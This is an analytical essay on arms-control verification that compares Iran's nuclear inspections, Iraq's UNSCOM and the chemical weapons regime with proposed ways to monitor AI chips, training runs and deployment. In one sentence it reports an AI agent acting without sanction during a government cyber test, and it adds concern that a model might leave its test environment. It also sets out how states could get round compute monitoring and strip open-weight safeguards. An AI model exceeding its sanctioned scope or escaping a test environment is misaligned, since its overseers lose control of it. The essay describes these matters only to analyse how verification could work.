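Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted closer inspection than any other country had agreed to. It provisionally applied the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. From January 2016, inspectors had daily access to the enrichment plant at Natanz, where instruments measured enrichment continuously. They also monitored the production of uranium ore concentrate and of the main centrifuge parts. Monitoring the centrifuge parts helped them check whether Iran's declarations were complete, because a secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges. If inspectors could account for every centrifuge made in Iran's known factories, Iran would have needed a secret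 centrifuge factory to supply a secret enrichment plant.

Access to suspected sites was slower. In August 2020 the agency reached an agreement with Iran, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, later told the board that inspectors had taken environmental samples at one of two places of concern, according to Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation. Uranium traces at several undeclared sites led to an investigation that is still open.

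The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol and modified Code 3.1. Inspectors continued to measure uranium at the declared enrichment plants, but they lost complementary access and could no longer verify what the centrifuge workshops made. Some cameras kept recording, but the agency could not see the footage, and in 2022 Iran had many of them removed. For four years, inspectors could still check much of what Iran declared, but they became less and less able to tell whether the declaration was complete.

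On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

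Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June, according to the IAEA's June 2026 report to its board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that portion, and the agency estimated the rest. At 60 per cent, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency and Western powers believe most of it is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

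Inspectors returned in late 2025 to many of the undamaged facilities, but not to the bombed ones. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister had agreed in September on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran ended that agreement in November, after the board passed another resolution. The foreign minister blamed the resolution for disrupting cooperation (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite pictures of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but it could not tell from the pictures what the vehicles carried. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped until a visit to the Bushehr power plant in June.

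On 9 September, the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). The vote was reportedly 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Iran's foreign ministry replied that inspectors had lost access because of the American and Israeli attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). The four governments behind the resolution accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections, but their joint statement cites the agency's view that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors out (UK Government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

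The agency's latest report, from 13 November 2026, describes little progress. The agency still does not know the exact location of the enrichment plant that Iran declared in June 2025, or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026), and nobody can inspect it. The quarter's only inspections in Iran were at Bushehr (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026). At the board's meeting on 19 November, the Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

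Grossi told the board in September that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's enriched uranium more than a year earlier, The Jerusalem Post reported. The term refers to the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera footage that lets an inspector say the material in a container today is what a colleague measured last year.

Once the chain breaks, inspectors have to find and measure everything again, then compare the total with the last figure they trusted. If they reach the tunnels and find 400 kg of the 60 per cent uranium, the missing 41 kg would contain about one significant quantity. The bombing might have scattered it, or someone might have driven it away, and measuring the remaining 400 kg would not show which.

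The centrifuges are harder to account for because inspectors have no recent figure to start from. They would have to reconstruct more than five years of production from factory records and purchases, and Iran holds most of those records.

### How much the nuclear record proves

Baker finds a more encouraging record in the strongest widely used system in each of three branches of nuclear arms control: IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, inspections under the INF and START treaties, and the worldwide sensors that detect nuclear tests. None of these systems has had a known major failure, and each detected every known attempt at a serious violation. The failures in Iraq, Libya and Syria occurred under an older, weaker system. Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities without having the protocol in force.

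But the sample is small. Baker counts at most a few known attempts to cheat each system, and a system that caught only half of all cheats would still catch three in a row one time in eight. The record also omits undiscovered violations, though this is probably a smaller problem because weapons programmes tend to come to light eventually through a test, a defector or a change of government.

The record also covers only periods when a state let the strong system operate. North Korea never accepted the protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. A state that plans to cheat can end its cooperation first. Other governments will notice and can treat this as a warning, but they will not learn what the state does next.

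Baker also observes that even where the older safeguards missed secret facilities, the weapons programmes all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. North Korea's programme was discovered more than a decade before its first test, but discovery did not prevent the test. This record is good evidence that inspectors with broad access can find hidden nuclear work, but much weaker evidence that a determined state will keep giving them that access.

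### From plutonium to chips and weights

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) argues that weapons a state can develop in secret, such as nuclear and chemical weapons, may need a formal verification regime. Military AI can also be developed in secret, but much of it lacks the physical properties that nuclear inspectors rely on.

| | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips | Model weights | Exploits |
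|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of production | Large specialised plants | A few very advanced factories | Thousands of chips for the largest models | Sometimes one skilled person |
| Unit an inspector can measure | Kilograms and enrichment | Number and type of chips | File size, which says little about ability | None that is useful |
| Is the original missing after a diversion? | Yes | Yes, if someone moves the chip | No | No |
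| Traces of past activity | Particles that last for years | Power and heat while running; perhaps logs | Few, if the owner wipes the disks | Few before an attack |

Baker gives two reasons why inspectors concentrate on nuclear material. Making it is the hardest step towards a bomb, and uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. Accounting also depends on material being missing from its original site once it is moved to a secret one. But if a state copies a model's weights to a second site, the first copy stays in place, unchanged. Inspectors could therefore confirm that every declared file was present without learning how many other copies existed.

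An exploit is even harder to account for. It may be only a few lines of code, and two teams can discover the same flaw independently, so there may be no supply chain to follow. The sceptics' second premise therefore holds for exploits and finished models. A state could leave them off its declaration, and none of a nuclear inspector's equipment would find them.

Advanced chips are the closest counterpart to nuclear material, and in some ways they are easier to count. An inspector can count chips exactly because they are separate objects, whereas plutonium in a processing plant is often in solution and partly inside pipes, which causes much of the error in measuring it.

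The error would come from chips that were never registered. If states left out 1 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate, about 200,000 would be missing. That would be enough for 20 data centres of 10,000 chips each, or for many more sites too small for satellites to find reliably.

Chips also resemble Iran's centrifuges, since a hidden facility would need them. Monitoring chip factories would reveal more about secret sites than searching the country building by building. This would be easier with chips than with centrifuges, because a few companies make nearly all the most advanced chips and most countries have to import them. A country that makes its own, as China increasingly does, would have to open its factories, or at least their records, to inspectors.

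Counting chips would not show what they had been used for. Plutonium diverted to a bomb is missing from the civilian stock, but a chip can switch from a permitted model to a forbidden one without leaving its rack. A computation also leaves no trace as durable as uranium dust. In North Korea, inspectors could estimate when someone had separated plutonium two or three years earlier, but inspectors who reached a data centre a month after a secret training run might find only idle chips and wiped disks, with the weights already moved elsewhere. They would have to rely on records made during the run, so monitoring inside the facility matters much more for AI than for nuclear material.

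A compute threshold would also be less stable than a plutonium threshold. The agency has used 8 kg of plutonium for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. A compute threshold would need regular revision because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, and Baker suggests updating it for this reason. Each reduction would bring smaller, harder-to-find clusters under the rule. However, unlike Iran's uranium, which will be as dangerous in 2050 as it is now, chips age quickly, so an unregistered stock would become less useful over the years.

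Baker is optimistic only about checking training that needs thousands of specialised chips. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of checking such training would be no worse than ones that states managed in nuclear arms control. The preparation includes developing secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing what runs on them, and setting up an initial system that everyone knows is incomplete but whose operators have the power to close the gaps quickly once governments want them closed.

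The nuclear cases support starting monitoring early. North Korea had done years of undeclared work before inspectors arrived, and inspectors have been unable to monitor Iran's centrifuge workshops since 2021. In both countries, inspectors had to ask the government they were inspecting to supply the missing history. If a chip register opened in 2027, inspectors would have the same problem with every chip sold before then, although sellers outside the country would hold some of the records.

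## What inspectors would need to see inside an AI programme

A complete chip register would show inspectors how much computing power a state has and where. But most proposed rules on military AI concern how a state uses that power, such as which models it trains, what it lets them control and whether an officer approves their decisions. To check compliance, inspectors would need records and files that companies and armed forces now keep private.

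| Evidence | What it would show | What it would leave open | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | How much computing a state can do, and where | What the chips compute; any unregistered chips | Chip makers, cloud providers, laboratories |
| Power and network data | When chips were busy, and whether many worked together | Which model they trained or ran, and why | Cloud providers, electricity companies |
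| Training records | The data, method and computation behind a model | Runs missing from the records; later changes to the model | Laboratories |
| Model weights | Which model exists and how it behaves in tests | Other copies; the tools and instructions users add | Laboratories; ministries for military versions |
| Evaluation results | What one version did under test conditions | What it could do with more time; whether units use that version | Laboratories, outside testers |
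| Deployment logs | What users asked for and what the model did | Anything done with copies that keep no logs | Laboratories, cloud providers, military units |
| Orders and rules of engagement | What commanders allowed | Whether units obeyed; how carefully officers judged | Defence ministries |
| Stores of unpatched software flaws | What a cyber force could exploit that day | Flaws kept elsewhere or found the next day | Intelligence services, cyber commands |

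Rules of engagement are a military's standing instructions on when it may use force. An unpatched flaw is a software flaw that the maker has not yet fixed.

The evidence inspectors need depends on the rule being checked. To check a limit on the size of training runs, they would want chip inventories, power data and training records. Companies hold most of these, and a government can order its companies to disclose them. To check the Shenzhen pledge on human involvement, inspectors would want deployment logs and orders, which defence ministries treat as secret.

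Several companies may each hold part of the evidence about one model. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and how much power they drew, but the customer may be the only one who knows what the chips computed. If the customer breaks a rule, inspectors also have to work out whether the provider or the host government knew about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring providers and governments to report any breach on their premises or territory. Inspectors could then take a report as evidence against the customer, and a failure to report as evidence that the provider or government was complicit.

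### How visible a large training run is

Suppose a treaty requires states to declare every training run above 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a US executive order of 2023 that has since lapsed. A high-end AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is less than half its advertised peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The run would therefore take:

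10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A chip-day is one chip working for one day, so a developer would need about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days. Each chip draws about a kilowatt, and somewhat more with cooling, so the site would draw 30 to 40 megawatts, three or four times the size that satellites reliably detect. At $30,000 each, a price that Baker and colleagues cite for the H100, the chips alone would cost about $870 million. Many people would also know about the run. The papers announcing GPT-4 and Gemini list 287 and 1,254 contributors.

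Inspectors at a declared site can use the same arithmetic to rule out a violation. Over 100 days, the 29,000 chips supply 2.9 million chip-days. Suppose inspectors confirm the operator's records that 2.5 million of these went to permitted work. The remaining 400,000 chip-days are enough for about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, a seventh of the threshold, so the operator cannot have broken the rule using this site alone in that time.

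Baker and colleagues call this method compute accounting. Its weakness is that unexplained chip-days add up. If the site left 400,000 chip-days unexplained every 100 days, it could complete a forbidden run in two years, and about seven such sites working together could complete one in 100 days. Plutonium accounting at a large plant has a similar problem.

### Three designs for monitoring data centres

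*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts with measures states could take almost immediately. Each state would declare its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would visit, check the identity of a random sample of chips and install cameras to catch anyone removing chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. They also expect developers to get better at training one model across many small sites.

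Chips could also report their own location. Servers at known places would send each chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. But the chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could reply from another machine. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could resist a major power, and estimate that better ones would take at least two years to develop.

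Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish that nobody is using them for a forbidden run. One way is for the developer to keep detailed records of its declared work and for inspectors to re-run randomly chosen portions in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the chips probably did what the developer declared. But re-running the work requires the developer's code and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets, so the two sides would first have to build a data centre that neither suspects of leaking them.

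Another of their proposals, which needs no access to code, is to limit the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data constantly, whereas a finished model answering questions in text sends out very little. A treaty could therefore allow fast connections only within small groups of chips, perhaps 128 each, with slow connections between groups. Inspectors would check the cables and watch them on camera. A single group of 128 chips would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit would hamper some permitted work, such as generating video, and it would fail if developers found a way to train with much less communication between chips.

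Scher and Thiergart also describe sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second, simpler processor that records or restricts what the chip does. They estimate that this would take one to two years to develop, and about another year to manufacture the boxes and fit them to existing chips.

Baker and colleagues break verification into four questions. Did the declared work happen as declared? Did it obey the rules? Did the declared data centres do any undeclared work? Are there any hidden data centres? A violator needs only one weak point. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching false records but a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful violator would build a hidden data centre and face about a 20 per cent chance of detection.

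They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle help to answer all four questions:

- Security features inside AI chips would record what each chip computes. They offer the fullest view, but researchers regularly find ways round such features. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions.
- Network taps would copy a sample of the data passing between chips. Engineers could add some taps to existing data centres, but to capture everything they would have to redesign the hardware that connects the chips.
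- Sensors would measure physical signs of work, such as power use and temperature. They are simple and fit existing chips, but they allow only an estimate of how much computing took place.
- Whistleblower programmes would give employees regular, private contact with inspectors, and perhaps a reward for reporting a breach.
- Interviews would give inspectors a chance to notice contradictions between employees' accounts.
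- National intelligence agencies would go on spying, which needs no cooperation from the other side. Third parties would find it hard to check what the agencies reported.

States could start using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence with little preparation, but these methods work best when many people know about a violation. That is more likely in a commercial laboratory, which employs hundreds of people who did not take the job expecting to keep state secrets, than in a military programme, which can pick a small team and watch it closely. The military team can also shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

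Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every evasion method they identified, but they expect that states could defeat the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. Mistakes in chip design could be very expensive, because engineers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

The third design comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models efficiently across scattered sites, that methods improve quickly, that armed forces use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover this work.

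One proposal is to attach purpose-built devices to a data centre's network. Each device would calculate a hash of the data passing through it, fixing a record of the computation without disclosing it. To check a computation, the inspected state would send the original data to a neutral data centre that the parties had built and secured together. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the hash, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

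Both sides would have to trust the network devices, which is easier than trusting a new AI chip because the devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing. The parties could test the devices or make them together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design, build and install such hardware with as little as several months of focused work. They also describe a version that uses security features already present in some AI chips.

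None of these designs would let inspectors establish today, with much confidence, what a rival's chips had computed. They could count chips at declared sites, examine cables, install cameras and interview staff. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation now, but could after five years of serious effort. Any delay in starting that work would delay verification too.

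Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term because they think access can often substitute for technology. An inspector who can read the code in the data centre has less need for sensors to infer what it is doing. Early verification therefore depends mainly on how much access governments will permit.

### Breaking into a network for $168

All three designs deal mainly with work that occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, but using a finished model can take far less. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before and after their release. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest test of hacking ability so far, a simulated company network with strong security controls. The institute had left a weak route for models to find in an earlier test, but it planted none in Zero Energy.

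OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, at a median cost of $429. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

If the whole $168 went on renting chips at $2 an hour, it would buy 84 chip-hours, or 3.5 chip-days, compared with 2.9 million for the training run. A data centre with 29,000 chips could do the computing for a thousand such attacks in about three hours. Satellite images would show nothing unusual, and inspectors who knew only the number of chips and the power they drew could not tell those three hours from any others.

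The sceptics' second premise, that a state can keep a capability undeclared, is therefore weakest when a state trains a very large model from scratch. But under a treaty that monitored only training, a government could learn that its rival had built a model capable of attacking its power grid without learning whether the rival was using the model.

Deployment logs would be the best evidence of use, at least when the attacker relied on a company's service. But the company itself may be slow to notice an attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not find out about a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, until a week after it happened. OpenAI then paused training new models for two weeks and increased its monitoring of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. A cyber command that runs its own copy of a model can decide whether to keep logs at all.

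### What outside testers can establish

The Zero Energy test is also a precedent for giving outsiders access to a powerful model. From 10 to 13 November, before the public release, the institute had access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. With the safeguards on, the testers would have learned more about the safeguards than about the model. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests. The institute also controlled the test network, which it had built with the security firm SpecterOps to a design reviewed by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

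The testers could conclude that the model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened network. This supported OpenAI's decision to rate the model "Critical", its highest category of cyber risk. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of the test. Nobody was defending the network, so the result does not show whether the model could avoid detection. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended, similar to the access an intruder already inside the network might have.

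The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning the model can do at least this much. Such tests are therefore better at proving a breach than compliance. If a treaty banned models that can take over a network like Zero Energy, 12 successes would be strong evidence of a violation. Twelve failures would be much weaker evidence of compliance, because a model that fails may need only more time or better instructions, as the institute notes about GPT-5.6 Sol.

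A test result also applies only to the version tested. The AI Security Institute found that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than the one it had tested earlier and was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the code and weights in a secure part of the chip, but they doubt that existing chips are secure enough for a test between major powers.

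The AI Security Institute says it has studied more than 30 advanced systems. Developers have reasons to cooperate with it, because they can learn about dangers before a release and the testers work for a friendly government. A rival's military would be in a very different position. If American testers wanted to repeat the experiment on a model belonging to China's armed forces, China would have to give them unrestricted use of a tool that might one day attack American networks. The testers could learn which defences stop it. They would also reveal something about their own side's defences, because a realistic test network reflects them. If China supplied an older, weaker model, the testers might have no way to tell.

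Testing can also go wrong. The AI Security Institute has reported unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its cyber tests, and in October 2026 it described changes to make its evaluations more secure. A military that lent a model to foreign testers would worry that the model might leave the test environment, as well as about what the testers might learn.

### Why compute is a weakening proxy

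A compute threshold is useful only while the amount of computation used to train a model is a reasonable guide to how dangerous the model is. Scher and Thiergart consider it a rough guide now but expect it to become less reliable.

Suppose better training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. A model that once took 29,000 chips 100 days to train would need about 9,700 chips to train in the same time after one year, 3,200 after two and 1,100 after three. After one year, the site would be around the smallest size that satellites reliably detect. After three, it would draw little more than a megawatt.

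Developers can also get better results from a finished model by running it longer on each problem. A threshold on training computation does not cover this extra computation, which takes place during inference. A state could keep its training run below the threshold and make up some of the difference by using more computation each time it ran the model. It could also take a permitted general model and train it further on military data, often with far less computation than the original training run.

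Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let a state skip the large training run. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares their hacking ability with that of the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The open models it tested in 2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

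If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability between about March and June 2027. The institute cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in 2026. If an open model does reach that level, a state that has never trained a large model could download it, remove its safeguards and run it on private computers. The developer would have published the model, so inspectors would know that it existed but not who was using it, and no government could recall the copies.

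Many military systems never come near a compute threshold. The software that guides a drone to a moving vehicle can be a small model trained in days on a few chips. Baker and colleagues include limits on military models among the rules their methods might verify, but note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow tasks. Their methods might show that a state had not trained a very large model for war planning, but inspectors would learn little from them about the state's drones.

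Because any fixed limit weakens over time, Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Judging by the institute's figures, defenders may have only four to seven months to prepare for new hacking abilities. That might be long enough to repair the most important software, but few governments could replace a power grid's control systems so quickly.

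### Weapons and command systems

Harack and colleagues are much less optimistic about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons than rules on data centres. They rate the prospects for weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Even with the most suitable methods, they expect detailed rules on weapons, and on other mobile devices that states use for sensitive purposes, to face severe political difficulties.

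A data centre stays in one place, and its owner can keep it away from other secrets. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities next to advanced military equipment. They also recommend research into data centres in containers, which inspectors could verify and monitor while the military moved them to undisclosed locations. A drone's AI is harder to separate from secrets because it shares a small body with the drone's sensors, radio and warhead. The drone may also fly to a battlefield where inspectors cannot follow.

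Cyber weapons are at least as difficult. Harack and colleagues consider robust agreements on creating them infeasible because states can develop and store them in secret. The Zero Energy result strengthens their case. Constantin reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, instead of only reusing known ones. Even if inspectors found a cyber command's store of unpatched flaws empty, the command could use such a model to start refilling it that night, and each attempt might cost only a few hundred dollars.

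How well inspectors could verify the Shenzhen pledge depends on where the AI runs. Much of the software for planning a major operation could run in a data centre. Network devices like those in the Oxford proposal might then make a fixed record of which model ran, what it recommended and when an officer's approval arrived. Inspectors would also need the rules of engagement to interpret the record, because an approval means little if the rules let the software proceed whenever an officer does not object within ten seconds.

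A drone that chooses a target after losing its radio link sends nothing through a data centre, so the only record may be on the drone. The obstacle to inspecting the planning software is political, because each military would have to let a rival help design devices for the network that carries its war plans.

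## Why states treat inspection as espionage

A military that let a rival help design devices for its command network would take an obvious risk, and governments have refused much smaller ones. In the early 1930s France wanted inspections to check proposed limits on armies and air forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors might discover how far its stocks of war material had run down. The minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If the French saw how low the stocks were, they might stop believing Britain's promise to help them against Germany.

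*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses this case and several others to test a general explanation for why arms control fails. The sceptics' third premise, that the access needed to settle doubts also exposes secrets, is based on the paper's argument.

### A minimum and a maximum

In their model, state B might arm in secret. State A watches B and can respond by arming or attacking. Under an agreement, B does not arm, and A offers it better terms in their other disputes. Inspections then have to meet two requirements:

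- Transparency sets a minimum level of access. A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B expects to lose by it.
- Security sets a maximum. A must not learn so much about B's forces that it would gain more by exploiting the knowledge than by keeping the agreement.

An agreement with inspections is possible only if the least inspection needed to detect cheating is no more than the inspected state can safely allow. The inspecting state can learn something useful without ruining the agreement, as long as it would gain less from using that information than from continuing to cooperate.

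Some invented numbers show how there can be no level of inspection that both states would accept. Suppose B would gain 30 points by cheating successfully and lose 20 if caught. If p is A's chance of catching B, then B has no incentive to cheat when 20p is at least 30(1 − p), so p must be at least 60 per cent. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 12 points to A, and that the secrets its inspectors pick up would be worth 24p points in a war or an arms race. A keeps the agreement only if 24p is no more than 12, so p can be at most 50 per cent. No value of p meets both conditions, so inspections good enough for A would reveal too much for B to accept.

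| Situation | Minimum p | Maximum p | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60% | 50% | No |
| Covering equipment cuts the value of what A learns by a third | 60% | 75% | Yes |
| A harsher response raises B's loss if caught from 20 to 45 | 40% | 50% | Yes |
| A's satellites alone give it a 60% chance | 60% | No inspections needed | Yes |

If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no limit on the access a state could safely allow. Coe and Vaynman show that the two states could then always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With enough access, A would immediately see B start to arm and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. In their account, arms control fails because of secrets kept close to the weapons, not because of mistrust alone.

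Inspectors need more access when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, or when the weapons are small or quick to produce. States will accept less access when the same buildings hold other secrets. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reflected both constraints. It provided for close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Access to those bases could have given the United States a list of targets.

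The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, the figure shows that the trade-off has mattered in some very large arms races, but not how often it was decisive.

### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

Iraq had better reason than most states to suspect its inspectors of spying. The ceasefire terms of April 1991 required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to verify this, while the International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had powers that few inspectors have matched. According to the United Nations, its staff could travel without notice, enter any site above or below ground, copy any record, interview people and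 send samples abroad. Governments lent it many of its experts, and by the end of 1999 more than a thousand people from over 40 countries had served on its teams.

Iraq's first declarations were false. It declared 48 operational missiles and kept 85 more, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), and it declared no biological weapons. In March 1992 it admitted keeping some weapons but said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer, so inspectors had to dig up the fragments and count them.

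UNSCOM, the UN inspection body in Iraq, accounted for most of the country's banned weapons. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reported that UNSCOM had traced 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and had supervised or confirmed the disposal of over 88,000 chemical munitions. Iraq had hidden the full extent of its biological programme until 1995, the year Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Some items were never found, including 550 mustard-agent shells that Iraq said it had lost. The review panel, chaired by Brazil's ambassador, concluded that most of the banned programmes were gone and that complete verification might be unattainable.

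The spying became public in early 1999. In January, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reported that American agents working under UN cover had listened to the units that guarded Saddam. The US government confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept the security services' coded radio messages, and said UNSCOM had asked for it. UNSCOM wanted to know how Iraq was hiding its weapons, and the units that hid them also guarded Saddam. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Washington gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts relevant to their work and kept the rest. Press reports said the intercepted material helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998.

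*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) describes an operation that UNSCOM had not asked for. UNSCOM had cameras at many of the more than 300 sites it monitored. Inspectors drove out to collect the tapes until 1996, when UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside that picked up ordinary Iraqi army communications unrelated to banned weapons. Officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control but thought discovery unlikely.

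The evidence for the hidden antennas is weaker than the evidence for the radio intercepts. Gellman relied on anonymous officials and classified documents, and the US government would neither confirm nor deny the story. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted it because Iraqi technicians often took the stations apart and should have found the antennas. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, said that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996. CBS News reported that he did not provide proof of all his claims.

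Iraq had already stopped the inspections in August 1998 and banned monitoring in October, and the inspectors left in December just before the bombing. The disclosures therefore did not end the inspections, but they made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. As the Amorim panel had recommended, UNMOVIC employed its own inspectors and took intelligence from governments without giving any back. Iraq did not admit its inspectors until November 2002. Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that Ekéus, his successor and the UN secretary-general all feared the charges would hamper verification of future agreements.

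Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, found that nearly all the obstruction involved sensitive places such as Saddam's palaces and the offices of his security service. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's model, each state knows what the other stands to lose from inspections, but Washington largely failed to see that Saddam feared for his life. The United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that Iraq did not have.

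Iraq was an extreme case because the inspecting power was also trying to overthrow the government it was inspecting. A US spokesman called the case unique because other arms-control arrangements are voluntary. A state that joins voluntarily can leave, which gives its rivals a reason not to abuse their access. But an intelligence service that abuses its access gets information immediately, and any damage to the agreement comes later.

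### Chemical plants and germ laboratories

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects a civilian industry full of trade secrets. States declare the plants that handle listed chemicals, and inspectors check the declarations on site. By the end of August 2025 they had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Companies can tolerate these inspections because inspectors have a narrow question to answer. Stock records, the layout of the pipes and a few samples can show that a pesticide factory is not making nerve agent, without revealing how it keeps its production costs low.

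The Chemical Weapons Convention provides challenge inspections for suspicions about other sites. The host cannot refuse one, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can block a request. Under managed access, the host may protect its secrets by removing papers, logging off computers and having inspectors pick rooms at random instead of seeing them all. It must then try to resolve the suspicion in some other way. It can also keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Chemical residues may well survive cleaning during that time, but an AI laboratory could wipe a model's weights in minutes.

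OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) records no request for a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. States have instead asked for improvised missions in places including Syria, Ukraine and Britain. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one after the chemical attack at Douma in April 2018, instead of bombing. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it learned of the site, may find nothing, and may face a request in return. The threat of a challenge inspection might still deter some cheating, but there is no way to tell, because no state has used the procedure.

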